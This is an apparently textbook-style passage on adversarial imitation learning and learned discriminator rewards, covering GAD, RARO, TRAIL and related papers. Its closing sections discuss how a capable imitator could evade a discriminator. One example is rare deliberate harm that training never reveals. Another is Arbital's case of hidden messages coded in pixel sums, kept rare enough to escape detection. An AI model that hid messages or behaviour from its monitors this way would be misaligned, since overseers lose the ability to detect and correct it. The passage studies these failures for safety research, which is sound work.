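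Ma and colleagues address this with *persistent negatives*. They keep a pool of recent comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier student's response. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this pool and half from the current student. The batch stays the same size, so the method needs no extra discriminator training. Unlike Kostrikov and colleagues, they still update the policy using only new responses.

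Their example has two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the current student does the reverse. With only current samples, the ideal scores differ by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

Recent students gave each kind half of the time. Mixing equal numbers of current and pooled responses gives 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap becomes

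log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = 2.01

A still scores higher, but the reward reacts less strongly to what may be a temporary change in the student.

But with only two kinds of response, this smaller gap would make almost no difference to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Ma and colleagues point out that realistic prompts have many kinds of response, and that pooling changes some gaps more than others. Pooling can then change the relative advantages or even the order of the scores.

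Pooling also introduces a bias. If the student improves until it gives A exactly 80 per cent of the time, as the teacher does, the two scores should be equal. But if the pool is still evenly split, the mixture contains 65 per cent A, and A scores 0.77 higher than B. The reward therefore pushes the student to give A more often than the teacher does, until the pool reflects the student's new behaviour. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling makes the reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds, but they assume this condition and do not show that it holds in training.

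The experiments used the two students mentioned above, three judges and four sets of prompts, with three pairs of training runs per student. When scores were averaged over the four sets for each student and judge, persistent negatives beat GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points. Persistent negatives also scored higher in all 24 individual comparisons, although these are not independent because they share prompts and trained students.

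The evidence that the discriminator became steadier is weaker. In one run of each method, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's response above a new student response, just before each of 748 updates. With GAD, accuracy fell below 50 per cent six times, with a low of 41 per cent and a standard deviation over time of 0.087. With persistent negatives, it fell below 50 per cent once, with a low of 46 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.068. They caution that these figures reflect changes in the student as well as the discriminator, and do not show how the method improved the final scores.

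The discriminator's accuracy averaged about 90 per cent in both runs, so for most of training it could easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's. GAD still improved the student's answers, which is another reason not to treat the judge's scores as a measure of imitation.

The pool also holds only 4,096 comparisons, which cover the latest 16 steps. If a fault disappears for more than 16 steps, the discriminator again has no examples of it.

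### When all the scores are nearly equal

GAD has a further weakness in how it combines its pairwise loss with GRPO. The discriminator learns to rank the teacher's responses above the student's, but GRPO uses its scores to compare the student's own eight responses with each other. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a discriminator can be good at telling teacher from student and still provide little information about which student response is best.

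Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and two student responses average 0. If both student responses score 0, the discriminator's loss is 0.13. If they score −1 and 1, the average loss rises to 0.18. For a given average, the loss is always lowest when the student's responses have equal scores. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' formula for the ideal score, which still varies between responses with different density ratios. But within a group, the loss does not directly encourage the discriminator to keep the scores apart.

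GRPO then magnifies the differences that remain. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 get the same advantages as scores of 1, 2 and 3. An error of 0.03 in one score could change the order of the first group but would hardly affect the second. When Cui and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with GAD, about 8.5 per cent of groups had a standard deviation below 15 per cent of the overall level, and this share did not fall during training.

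Their remedy adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's scores towards a fixed bell-shaped distribution. They also rescale the scores before computing advantages, to enlarge the bigger differences. On LMSYS prompts, these changes raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 48.4 with plain GAD to 50.2, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 42.6 to 44.7. The Llama model scored 43.0 with SeqKD. A possible drawback is that the extra term also pushes scores apart when the responses are equally close to the teacher's, so the reward no longer estimates only the density ratio.

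### A critic that reasons before it compares

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies adversarial training to reasoning problems. Developers usually train models on such problems with a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer, but many tasks don't have one. The paper's method, *relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation* (RARO), needs only questions and expert answers.

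One language model plays two roles. As the *policy*, it reasons in writing and then answers a question. As the *critic*, it compares that answer with the expert's, without being told which is which, reasons about the two, and either picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. On mathematics, the rewards are

| Critic's decision | Reward to critic | Reward to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
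| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

When the critic's chance of identifying the expert is below 0.55, it gets a higher average reward by declaring a tie than by guessing. Ties also help the policy, because when two answers are equally good, a guessing critic would give it 0 or 1 at random, whereas a tie always gives it 0.6. In one experiment, the critic settled on declaring a tie in about 70 per cent of comparisons after roughly 150 steps.

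Cai and colleagues store all earlier policy answers and draw half of the critic's training comparisons from them, so that the critic can still recognise old tricks. They also exclude responses that exceed a length limit and drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which, according to Cui and colleagues' analysis, magnifies small differences. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards individual tokens of the reasoning. It also uses stored examples, as well as extra discriminator updates and a cap on the reward.

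Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains varied mathematics problems, and its expert data included only final answers. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem from a short description of a published one, and GPT-5 judges which of the two is better. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate against the published poems for the third, all as percentages.

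| Task | Parameters | Before training | Supervised | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7.8 | – |
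| Poetry | 3 billion | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO nearly matched verifier-based training on Countdown. On DeepMath, it achieved 55 to 60 per cent of the improvement from using a verifier. Supervised training on answers alone is a weak baseline on DeepMath, since it gives the model no examples of reasoning and made the two larger models slightly worse.

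The mathematics tasks are also easier for the critic than tasks without a verifier. On DeepMath, the expert's answer is the correct one, so part of the critic's job is much like checking an answer against a key. If the policy's answer is equivalent to the expert's, the critic can declare a tie, which gives the policy a reliable reward of 0.6 for being right. The poetry result is better evidence for the method's intended use on tasks without a verifier, although it depends on GPT-5's preferences.

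RARO's critic remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to run a knockout tournament between them. Accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent.

### What holds the contest together

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the smallest DeepMath model, which scored 41.3 with all components included. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

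| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without stored answers | 35.4 |
| Critic does not reason in writing | 35.9 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |

The result without stored answers matters most for comparing frozen and co-trained discriminators. That critic was still learning alongside the policy, yet its rewards began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the policy cycling through tricks that the critic had stopped recognising. Eventually the critic output a tie every time, and learning stopped. Co-training alone therefore does not prevent exploitation, and the discriminator may also need examples of the policy's past behaviour. Keeping every old answer, as RARO does, protects against longer cycles than Ma and colleagues' 16-step history does.

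Without written reasoning, the critic also ended up constantly outputting ties. The smaller drops in the last two rows are less certain because they are not much larger than the error.

Even the full method was unsteady on poetry, where the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated. Validation scores also oscillated, though they rose overall. Cai and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best validation score for each method, so, as with GAD, the final results do not show how much performance varied during training. On Countdown, RARO also needed more updates than verifier-based training, and each update took 15 per cent longer. On DeepMath, each update took 32 per cent longer.

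### Longer tasks, larger models and the model's own past

The largest student in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the largest trained with RARO had 7 billion. The trend may not continue in larger models. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4 to 49.7 per cent when the model size increased from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the accuracy of verifier-based training fell by a similar amount.

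The tasks were short as well. GAD's students wrote at most 1,536 tokens, and RARO trained with a budget of 2,048. None of the language models had to use tools or complete a long task in which one action changes what the model encounters next. A single score for such a task would reveal little about which step went wrong, and the discriminator would have far more material in which to find an easy way to tell the agent from the reference.

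GAD uses a stronger model as its reference, and RARO uses a set of expert answers, so in both cases moving closer to the reference is itself an improvement. A developer who wants to prevent drift during further training would instead use the model's own earlier behaviour as the reference. The improvement would then have to come from a separate task reward, as in ORPO.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference would be identical, so the discriminator would have nothing to learn until the policy changed, and a warm-up like GAD's would serve no purpose. For single responses, a KL penalty already measures the same drift, so a discriminator would be useful mainly on long tasks.

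## When the discriminator relies on irrelevant features

A discriminator learns to use any difference that helps it tell the reference samples from the agent's, even one that has nothing to do with the task. In camera images, the difference could be the lighting, the position of the camera or the demonstrator's arm at the edge of the frame. In text, it could be a habit of numbering every step. If the agent can't change the feature, it earns a low reward however well it acts, and if it can, it earns a high reward for copying something irrelevant to the task.

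### An accurate discriminator with little to teach

In the earlier motorway example, the careful driver accelerates in 30 per cent of merges and brakes in 10 per cent, while the agent does the reverse. Suppose the discriminator also receives camera images. The driver made 99 per cent of her merges at dusk, the agent makes 99 per cent of its merges in daylight, and the light does not affect how either drives. A discriminator that uses only image brightness is then right 99 per cent of the time.

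An ideal discriminator would use both the brightness and the action, and add their logits. Daylight contributes log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, and accelerating contributes 1.10 as before. The total is −3.5, which gives D = 0.03. The table shows the effect on the reward −log(1 − D).

| Behaviour | Reward, same light in both sets | Reward in daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1.39 | 0.030 |
| Hold speed | 0.69 | 0.010 |
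| Brake | 0.29 | 0.003 |

The difference in reward between accelerating and braking shrinks from 1.10 to less than 0.03. One in a hundred of the agent's merges happens at dusk, when even braking earns 3.5, so random changes in the light affect the reward far more than the agent's actions do.

With the logit as the reward, the gap would stay at 2.2, because daylight subtracts the same 4.6 from every action. But a constant penalty of that size can create the termination bias described earlier. The calculation also assumes an ideal discriminator, and a real network may never learn to use the actions. When the light is the same in both sets, using the actions improves the discriminator's score by 0.105. Once the network uses the brightness, adding the actions improves the score by only 0.004, about 24 times less. A network that uses only the brightness gives accelerating and braking the same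 reward under every formula.

### Two extra blocks on the table

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found this problem in simulated robot arms that learned to handle objects from camera images. For each task, people steered the arm through 100 demonstrations. The discriminator took single observations as input, without the actions. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the agent scored a point for every step at which the task was complete.

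They argue that the problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can identify the agent by its clumsy movements. As those movements become more like the expert's, the discriminator has to rely more on other differences, so the reward becomes less informative.

*Early stopping* can be added to GAIL to limit the discriminator's reliance on irrelevant features. It ends an agent's episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row. Success then remains rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still treat it as a sign of the expert.

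With early stopping, GAIL scored about 165 on lifting a red block. When Żołna and colleagues added two irrelevant blocks to the table, the score fell to about 30. Without early stopping, GAIL usually made no progress with the extra blocks present. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration from those positions regardless of what the arm did.

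Two tests support this explanation. Żołna and colleagues first ran the discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations. Its D was below 0.5 for these but approached 1 for the original demonstrations, so it had learned to recognise those particular recordings rather than human skill. The researchers then started the agent's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer identified the agent. GAIL with early stopping did much better, which is strong evidence that the positions had caused the failure.

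They also trained agents with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, as if the discriminator separated the two perfectly. With the extra blocks, these agents scored less than 5. On plain lifting, they reached about half the score of the paper's own method, even though their own actions never earned any reward. This is probably because the replay buffer also contained the demonstrations, so the critic could learn to assign high value to states that resembled the expert's. A moderate score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator's reward is informative.

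### Training the discriminator to fail on selected frames

The paper's remedy, TRAIL, needs two extra sets of observations, one from the expert and one from the agent, which differ only in irrelevant ways. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the agent's, it must be using something other than skill.

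With G as GAIL's usual discriminator objective, TRAIL maximises

G(all frames) − G(early frames)

The second term trains the discriminator to classify early frames less accurately, which discourages it from using block positions or lighting. The term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of those frames correctly. Without this cutoff, the discriminator could keep improving its objective by confidently mislabelling them.

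The table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over random seeds. *Augmentation* means randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation, and adding noise.

| Method | Lift | Lift, no augmentation | Extra blocks | Extra blocks, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 | 30 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 165 | 180 | 10 |

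TRAIL solved the version with extra blocks, but only with augmentation. Żołna and colleagues conclude that TRAIL removes irrelevant associations automatically, without any knowledge of what they might be. However, the last column suggests that the constraint was not enough by itself and that the designer also has to know that the early frames contain no useful behaviour.

On four other tests (lifting, two kinds of stacking and inserting a block), TRAIL performed as well as the human demonstrators. GAIL with early stopping did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion. An agent trained on the true task reward, with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, solved only lifting, probably because that reward stayed at zero until the task was complete. TRAIL also worked when the gripper was light in one set of images and dark in the other, a difference that lowered the score of GAIL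 with early stopping.

General methods of regularising the discriminator helped less. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply a network's output can change, was only slightly better than plain GAIL and still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator needs the red block's position to judge whether the arm has lifted it, so making it less sensitive to positions in general would also remove useful information. A tiny discriminator given fixed, random image features and combined with early stopping did better than behavioural cloning but clearly worse than TRAIL.

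Using early frames requires no extra recordings, and any number from 1 to 20 worked well. Performance declined gradually with more than 20, presumably because later frames show the arm starting the task. The method could fail on the slip road if the driver enters at a sensible speed and the agent doesn't, because TRAIL would then train the discriminator to ignore a difference that matters. Early frames also don't show irrelevant differences that appear only later, such as a person's habit of pausing before the final movement. Żołna and colleagues accept that suitable frames may not exist for every task, and they tested TRAIL only in simulation.

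### Different lighting and different bodies

When a designer already knows what differs, a more direct remedy is to remove that information before it reaches the discriminator. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) does this for videos in which the expert and the agent have the same body but different lighting or colours. Its method, C-LAIfO, makes two randomly altered copies of each short video clip and trains a network, the *encoder*, to give both copies nearly the same compressed description. If the alterations change only the brightness, the encoder has to leave brightness out of the description. The discriminator and the policy then use the description instead of the image.

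When only the lighting differed, C-LAIfO averaged a return of 895, compared with 65 for the best of three alternatives. With a larger mismatch, it averaged 509 and the best alternative averaged 206, but the standard deviations were 235 and 210. Two of the alternatives used the same random alterations, so the alterations alone do not explain the improvement.

The alterations also have to suit the mismatch. When Giammarino and colleagues used a general mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes on a lighting mismatch, the agent struggled to learn the task, as it did with no alterations. They call this dependence the method's main limitation.

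In other C-LAIfO experiments, the agent received the discriminator's reward plus a task reward that was hard to earn by chance. When a robot hand had to open a door under different lighting, C-LAIfO scored 165 and the version without contrastive training scored 106, with a standard deviation of 75 across runs. For hammering under different lighting, they scored 183 and 181. An irrelevant visual difference therefore does not always prevent learning when the agent also receives a task reward.

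Differences in body are harder to match than differences in lighting. In *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider cases such as a simulated Cheetah that learns to run from videos of a Walker, which has a different body. They train an encoder against an additional discriminator, which is trained to identify the body in each frame. The encoder learns to produce features that don't reveal the body, but those features must also be detailed enough for another network to reconstruct the image.

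This requires videos of random behaviour from both bodies, which show what each looks like without the skill. (Żołna and colleagues found that random behaviour worked about as well as early frames in TRAIL.) But the Walker's videos also include expert running that the Cheetah can't yet produce, so an encoder that removed every difference between the two sets of videos would also remove information about the skill. The reconstruction requirement reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

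Kim and colleagues also train a network to score later frames of a demonstration higher, from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the end. This assumes that later frames are closer to the goal, which is reasonable for reaching a target but not for holding a steady position.

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) removes fixed features another way, by giving the discriminator the differences between successive states so that it can't memorise the teacher's states. Anything that stays constant, such as the position of an unused block, cancels out. Some useful information is lost too, because a car waiting safely in a queue and a car blocking the slip road both show no change.

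A mismatch can also come from the designer's settings. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL in a simulation of a robot that plays Klask, a table game in which players hit a ball with magnetic pegs. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second in each direction, but the GAIL agent could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65 per cent of steps. To find out what the discriminator had learned, they varied only the distance between the peg and the ball in expert samples. D was higher when the peg was closer, as it should be, but ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. The agent played poorly and mostly stayed near the centre.

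Speed alone might have been enough to separate the two sets, so the discriminator may have had little need to use the ball. Sohm and colleagues say their experiment can't establish this. The discriminator's accuracy was only 55 to 60 per cent, which is surprisingly low if it was using such an obvious difference. However, they stopped training it whenever its accuracy on the agent's samples passed 75 per cent, which may have kept it from using the difference fully. Designers can still easily check any discriminator by varying one feature at a time.

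### Style and correctness in written reasoning

If a text discriminator is trained with every expert solution as positive and every model solution as negative, it can separate them by phrasing, layout or length without checking the reasoning. This may be acceptable when a developer wants the student to sound like the teacher, as in GAD, but it is a poor way to train a model to do mathematics.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces these labels. Its method, R-AIRL, sorts solutions as follows:

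- *Positive*: expert solutions, and the model's own solutions if their final answer agrees with the expert's.
- *Negative*: the model's solutions with a different final answer, and expert solutions with deliberate errors.

Both groups now contain the model's writing and the expert's writing, so style is a much less reliable way to tell the groups apart. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a program creates the errors by changing a number, reversing an operation or swapping the answer with an earlier result. For medical and general science questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

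In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31 per cent of GSM8K problems when trained with expert-against-model labels and 56 per cent when trained with answer-agreement labels. The correlation between reward and correctness also rose, from 0.18 to 0.47.

Adding the corrupted expert solutions left accuracy between 56 and 58 per cent, but made the reward better at comparing solutions. It ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 62 per cent of the time with the original labels, 77 per cent with answer agreement and 85 per cent with all the corruptions. The reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

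The main experiments used three larger models. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly after supervised training on the expert solutions, after R-AIRL with one judgement per solution, and after training on a reward for correct answers.

| Questions | Model | Supervised | R-AIRL | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
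| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason (medical) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason (medical) | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason (medical) | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat supervised training in seven of the nine comparisons, but only the gains on GSM8K are large. The other four gains are between 0.4 and 1.7 points, within each score's margin of error of about two points. Judging every token instead of the whole solution was less stable, and in one case lowered GSM8K accuracy to 38.4 per cent.

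The correct-answer reward did better in all nine rows. When the expert's answer is right, checking for agreement with it is almost the same as checking correctness, so a developer who has those answers could reward agreement directly. The learned reward is more useful for new questions that have no expert answer. Using it to pick the best of 16 attempts gave higher accuracy than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, although many of the gains were small.

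Answer agreement also mislabels some solutions. A solution with bad reasoning but the right answer counts as a positive example. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, a random guess would be right about one time in ten. A solution that is sound until an error in the last line counts as a negative example, as does a correct solution when the expert is wrong.

The paper tested whether the reward can locate errors, but the result does not settle how much these mistakes matter. In the best version, the reward fell most sharply within seven tokens of the error in 86 per cent of cases, 30 percentage points above chance. But the errors were altered numbers and swapped operations, much like those the discriminator had trained on, and naturally occurring reasoning mistakes may be harder to find.

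### What the samples cannot settle

Better optimisation would not remove the need for these choices. The driver's recordings differ from the agent's in how often the car accelerates and how light it is outside, and nothing in the samples indicates which difference matters. If the task were to drive safely at dusk, the light would matter too. Żołna and colleagues make the same point, citing research on causality, where data often cannot identify a cause without further assumptions.

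The designer therefore has to decide which features matter, by choosing frames without skilled behaviour, alterations that leave the task unchanged, or a part of the output that must be correct. A wrong choice can do harm. For example, an agent whose encoder ignores brightness may copy a driver well at any time of day but fail to detect the brake lights of the car in front.

The choice of reference can reduce how much the designer has to know. A base policy can run in the same simulator as the agent, with the same camera, body, lighting and starting positions, so the discriminator can't use any of these to tell the two sets apart. This extends the approach of Żołna and colleagues, who gave the agent the demonstrations' block positions. Any remaining systematic difference must come from the policies, although it could still be harmless, such as driving slightly closer to the left of the lane.

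## What fooling the discriminator does not prove

A discriminator can rely on an irrelevant difference, such as lighting, and can also miss an important one. When it can no longer tell the agent from the reference, the agent matches the reference only in ways that the discriminator can represent and that a finite number of samples can reveal.

### Distance relative to a class of functions

Suppose the careful driver always merges at 25 metres per second, while the agent merges at 20 half the time and 30 the other half. A discriminator whose logit is a straight-line function of speed can't separate them, because their average speeds are equal. Its best output is 0.5 for every merge. Every speed then earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to stop merging at 20, even if that is dangerous.

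Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define a distance that depends on what the discriminator can represent. In its simplest form it is

d_F = max over f in F of | E_ref[ f ] − E_agent[ f ] |

In the distance d_F, F is the class of functions available to the discriminator. A version of d_F with logarithms gives the original adversarial objective. If F contains only straight lines with a slope of at most 1, the distance between the driver and the agent is zero. Adding the function |speed − 25| raises the distance to 5, because this function averages 0 for the driver and 5 for the agent. If F contains every function with a slope of at most 1, d_F is the Wasserstein distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

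*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to policies and treats each function in the class as a possible reward. Two policies at distance zero earn the same average reward under every function in the class. This guarantee is useful if the class includes the reward the designer cares about, but otherwise the agent can fool the discriminator and still do badly on that reward.

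### Why a richer discriminator is not enough

With finite data, an unrestricted discriminator separates even perfect copies, so a larger discriminator is not a reliable remedy. Arora and colleagues compare a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions with a finite sample drawn from it. For any realistic sample size, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two takes its maximum value, as it would if they did not overlap. The discriminator that memorised block positions in the robot experiments failed in a similar way.

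Restricting the discriminator solves this problem. Arora and colleagues prove that for a network with p parameters, about p/ε² samples (ignoring constants and a logarithm) are enough for the measured distance to be within ε of the true one. But the same theorem implies that the network can hardly distinguish a distribution from a collection of about p/ε² samples drawn from it. With a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is roughly 100 million samples. An agent that could only replay 100 million recorded merges would pass, even though it couldn't respond to any other situation. Giving the discriminator more data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

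A mixture of a moderate number of generators can provably fool any discriminator of a given size, whatever the target distribution, provided each generator can produce any single point. A generator that fools the discriminator may therefore have learned much less than the full distribution.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) is more optimistic. It shows that a class of networks can separate every pair of different distributions if weighted sums of its members can approximate any bounded continuous function. It also shows that a small enough class gives reliable estimates from finite data, and argues that several methods in use already meet both conditions. The two papers are compatible because the distance between two different distributions can always be above zero but still be too small to measure for some very different pairs.

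For GAIL, Chen and colleagues prove that the learned policy's distance from the expert exceeds the best achievable distance by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps, so four times as much data halves the excess. The excess also grows with the richness of the reward class, so a designer who chooses a richer class to detect more differences between the policy and the expert will estimate those differences less accurately.

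The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that training finds a nearly optimal policy for the recorded data, and that the expert's behaviour settles into a steady pattern in which early events soon stop mattering. The last assumption suits a walking robot better than a single merge.

A separate theorem covers training, but only when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and extra terms make the problem smoother. Alternating updates then approach a *stationary point*, where both networks' gradients are zero, but the policy there need not match the expert. In the paper's experiments, these simpler rewards trained more stably but performed slightly worse than neural-network rewards, which the theorem does not cover.

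### The argument that a catastrophe would be easy to spot

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) bases a safety argument on indistinguishability. It argues that advanced systems trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, and a system that both gained control and let everyone die would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human".

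Their argument concerns supervised learning, in which the system learns to predict recorded human actions. Applying it to adversarial imitation requires several further conditions.

The discriminator must be able to recognise a harmful act from its inputs. One that receives only joint angles can recognise an odd walk, but it can't tell whether the robot is walking towards a person.

Second, the act must occur during training. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like the driver except in one episode in 100,000, when it deliberately causes a crash. In 10,000 training episodes, the chance of at least one such crash is about 10 per cent. If the functions in F range from 0 to 1, the crashes add at most 0.00001 to d_F. If the agent would cause harm only in a situation that never arises in training, that harm adds nothing to d_F. The discriminator might still penalise the act if given an example of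 it, but the policy would never have learned to avoid it.

Third, the penalty must be large enough. As in the music system, the reward −log(1 − D) can't fall below zero, so a large enough gain in task reward can make up for even an act that is obviously unlike anything a human would do.

Finally, the agent has to become hard to distinguish from the demonstrator. An agent can improve without meeting this condition, as GAD's student did while the discriminator could still easily recognise its answers.

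### Hidden messages

A capable imitator might also differ from people in ways the discriminator can't detect. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an AI alignment article on the website Arbital, gives an example. People answer a request with photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs that contain hidden messages. If the discriminator can't detect the messages, training doesn't penalize the imitator for including them.

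The article's alternative to judging a sample is *retrodiction*. The imitator must give probabilities for possible answers, and the designer scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss is one example.

Suppose the imitator signals "yes" by making the sum of a photograph's pixel values even, while the sums in real photographs are even half the time. If it gives even sums a probability of 0.99, its average log-probability for this feature on real photographs is −2.31, compared with −0.69 for an imitator that gives them a probability of 0.5. The designer doesn't have to know about the code, because the imitator's score falls whenever a real photograph has an odd sum.

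Retrodiction does not reliably rule out hidden messages if they are rare, although Arbital lists their absence as one of its advantages. An imitator that forces an even sum in one photograph in a hundred gives even sums a probability of 0.505. This lowers its average score by about 0.00005, which a designer would be unlikely to notice.

One drawback of retrodiction, acknowledged in the article, is that calculating a probability can be much harder than producing a sample. For example, a program can easily multiply two large secret primes and print the result, but calculating how likely it was to print a particular number may require factorising that number. So even if a program can imitate a person efficiently, it may not be able to efficiently assign a high probability to what the person did.

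The other drawback of retrodiction is that its score does not show how good the imitator is in absolute terms. If people always solve a Sudoku puzzle and the imitator can't, a discriminator can identify the imitator by checking the grid. Retrodiction instead scores the imitator by the log-probability it gives the correct solution, which is about −110 if it fills 50 blank cells at random. That score is terrible for a puzzle with one solution, but could be excellent for a long paragraph that a person might have written in many ways. To interpret it, the designer needs to know how much people's answers vary.

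### Meeting halfway

So far, only the agent has adapted. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the person being imitated should adapt too. In his proposal, Hugh is the human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI system that imitates him, and Eva is another AI system that acts as the discriminator.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced each result. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, and Hugh tries to look like Arthur but must still complete the task. Training stops when Eva can't tell them apart, or when one of them can find no further way to fool her.

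Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also from Christiano's blog, shows why Hugh's help might be useful. In a video game, the human player sometimes collects a star, but the agent can't learn to do this. Eva may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An agent trained on that rule chases stars and scores few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human in other ways. If Hugh inspects Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, Eva has to find another difference, and the agent can learn from the parts of the game it can play.

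Christiano calls what Arthur can learn this way the *intersection* of Hugh and Arthur. A task is in the intersection if each of them can complete it in a way that Eva can't distinguish from the other's. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, moving is not in the intersection, even though both of them can move.

The argument assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. If Arthur is still failing when training ends, Eva can distinguish him from Hugh, who always succeeds. She must then have divided the ways of completing the task into a "Hugh" group, none of which Arthur can learn, and an "Arthur" group, none of which Hugh can learn. No method is then available to both, so the task is outside the intersection.

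The intersection therefore depends on Eva's ability as well as on Hugh's and Arthur's. If Eva is much more capable than Arthur, she can always find some sign that the work is his, and the intersection may contain no useful task. If she is much less capable, Arthur can fool her without doing the task well. Christiano notes that experiments with adversarial models show that the two need roughly equal ability. Chi and colleagues' later result with an oversized discriminator is consistent with this.

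This need for parity conflicts with the safety argument. Eva can catch every harmful difference only if she is at least as good at finding differences as Arthur is at hiding them, but she can't teach him anything if she wins every time. Hugh's cooperation eases the conflict by removing harmless differences that Eva would otherwise use, but it doesn't help her find hidden differences.

Hugh also has to understand Eva's rule well enough to work around it, perhaps with help from other AI systems. To reduce Hugh's work after training, Christiano suggests carrying out most of Arthur's actions directly and calling on Hugh only occasionally. Each time, the system pauses before acting, Hugh produces his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. Arthur gains a point if she is wrong and loses one if she is right. Arthur can't earn more than a human-like action would earn,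 so the scheme needs another method if he is to do better than the abilities he shares with Hugh allow. Christiano proposes the scheme but doesn't report an experiment.

### What behaviour does not reveal

Two imitators can produce the same behaviour by different internal processes. For example, one might make its random choices with true random numbers and the other with a fixed formula, and a discriminator that sees only their choices could not distinguish them. That difference is harmless, but other internal differences might not be.

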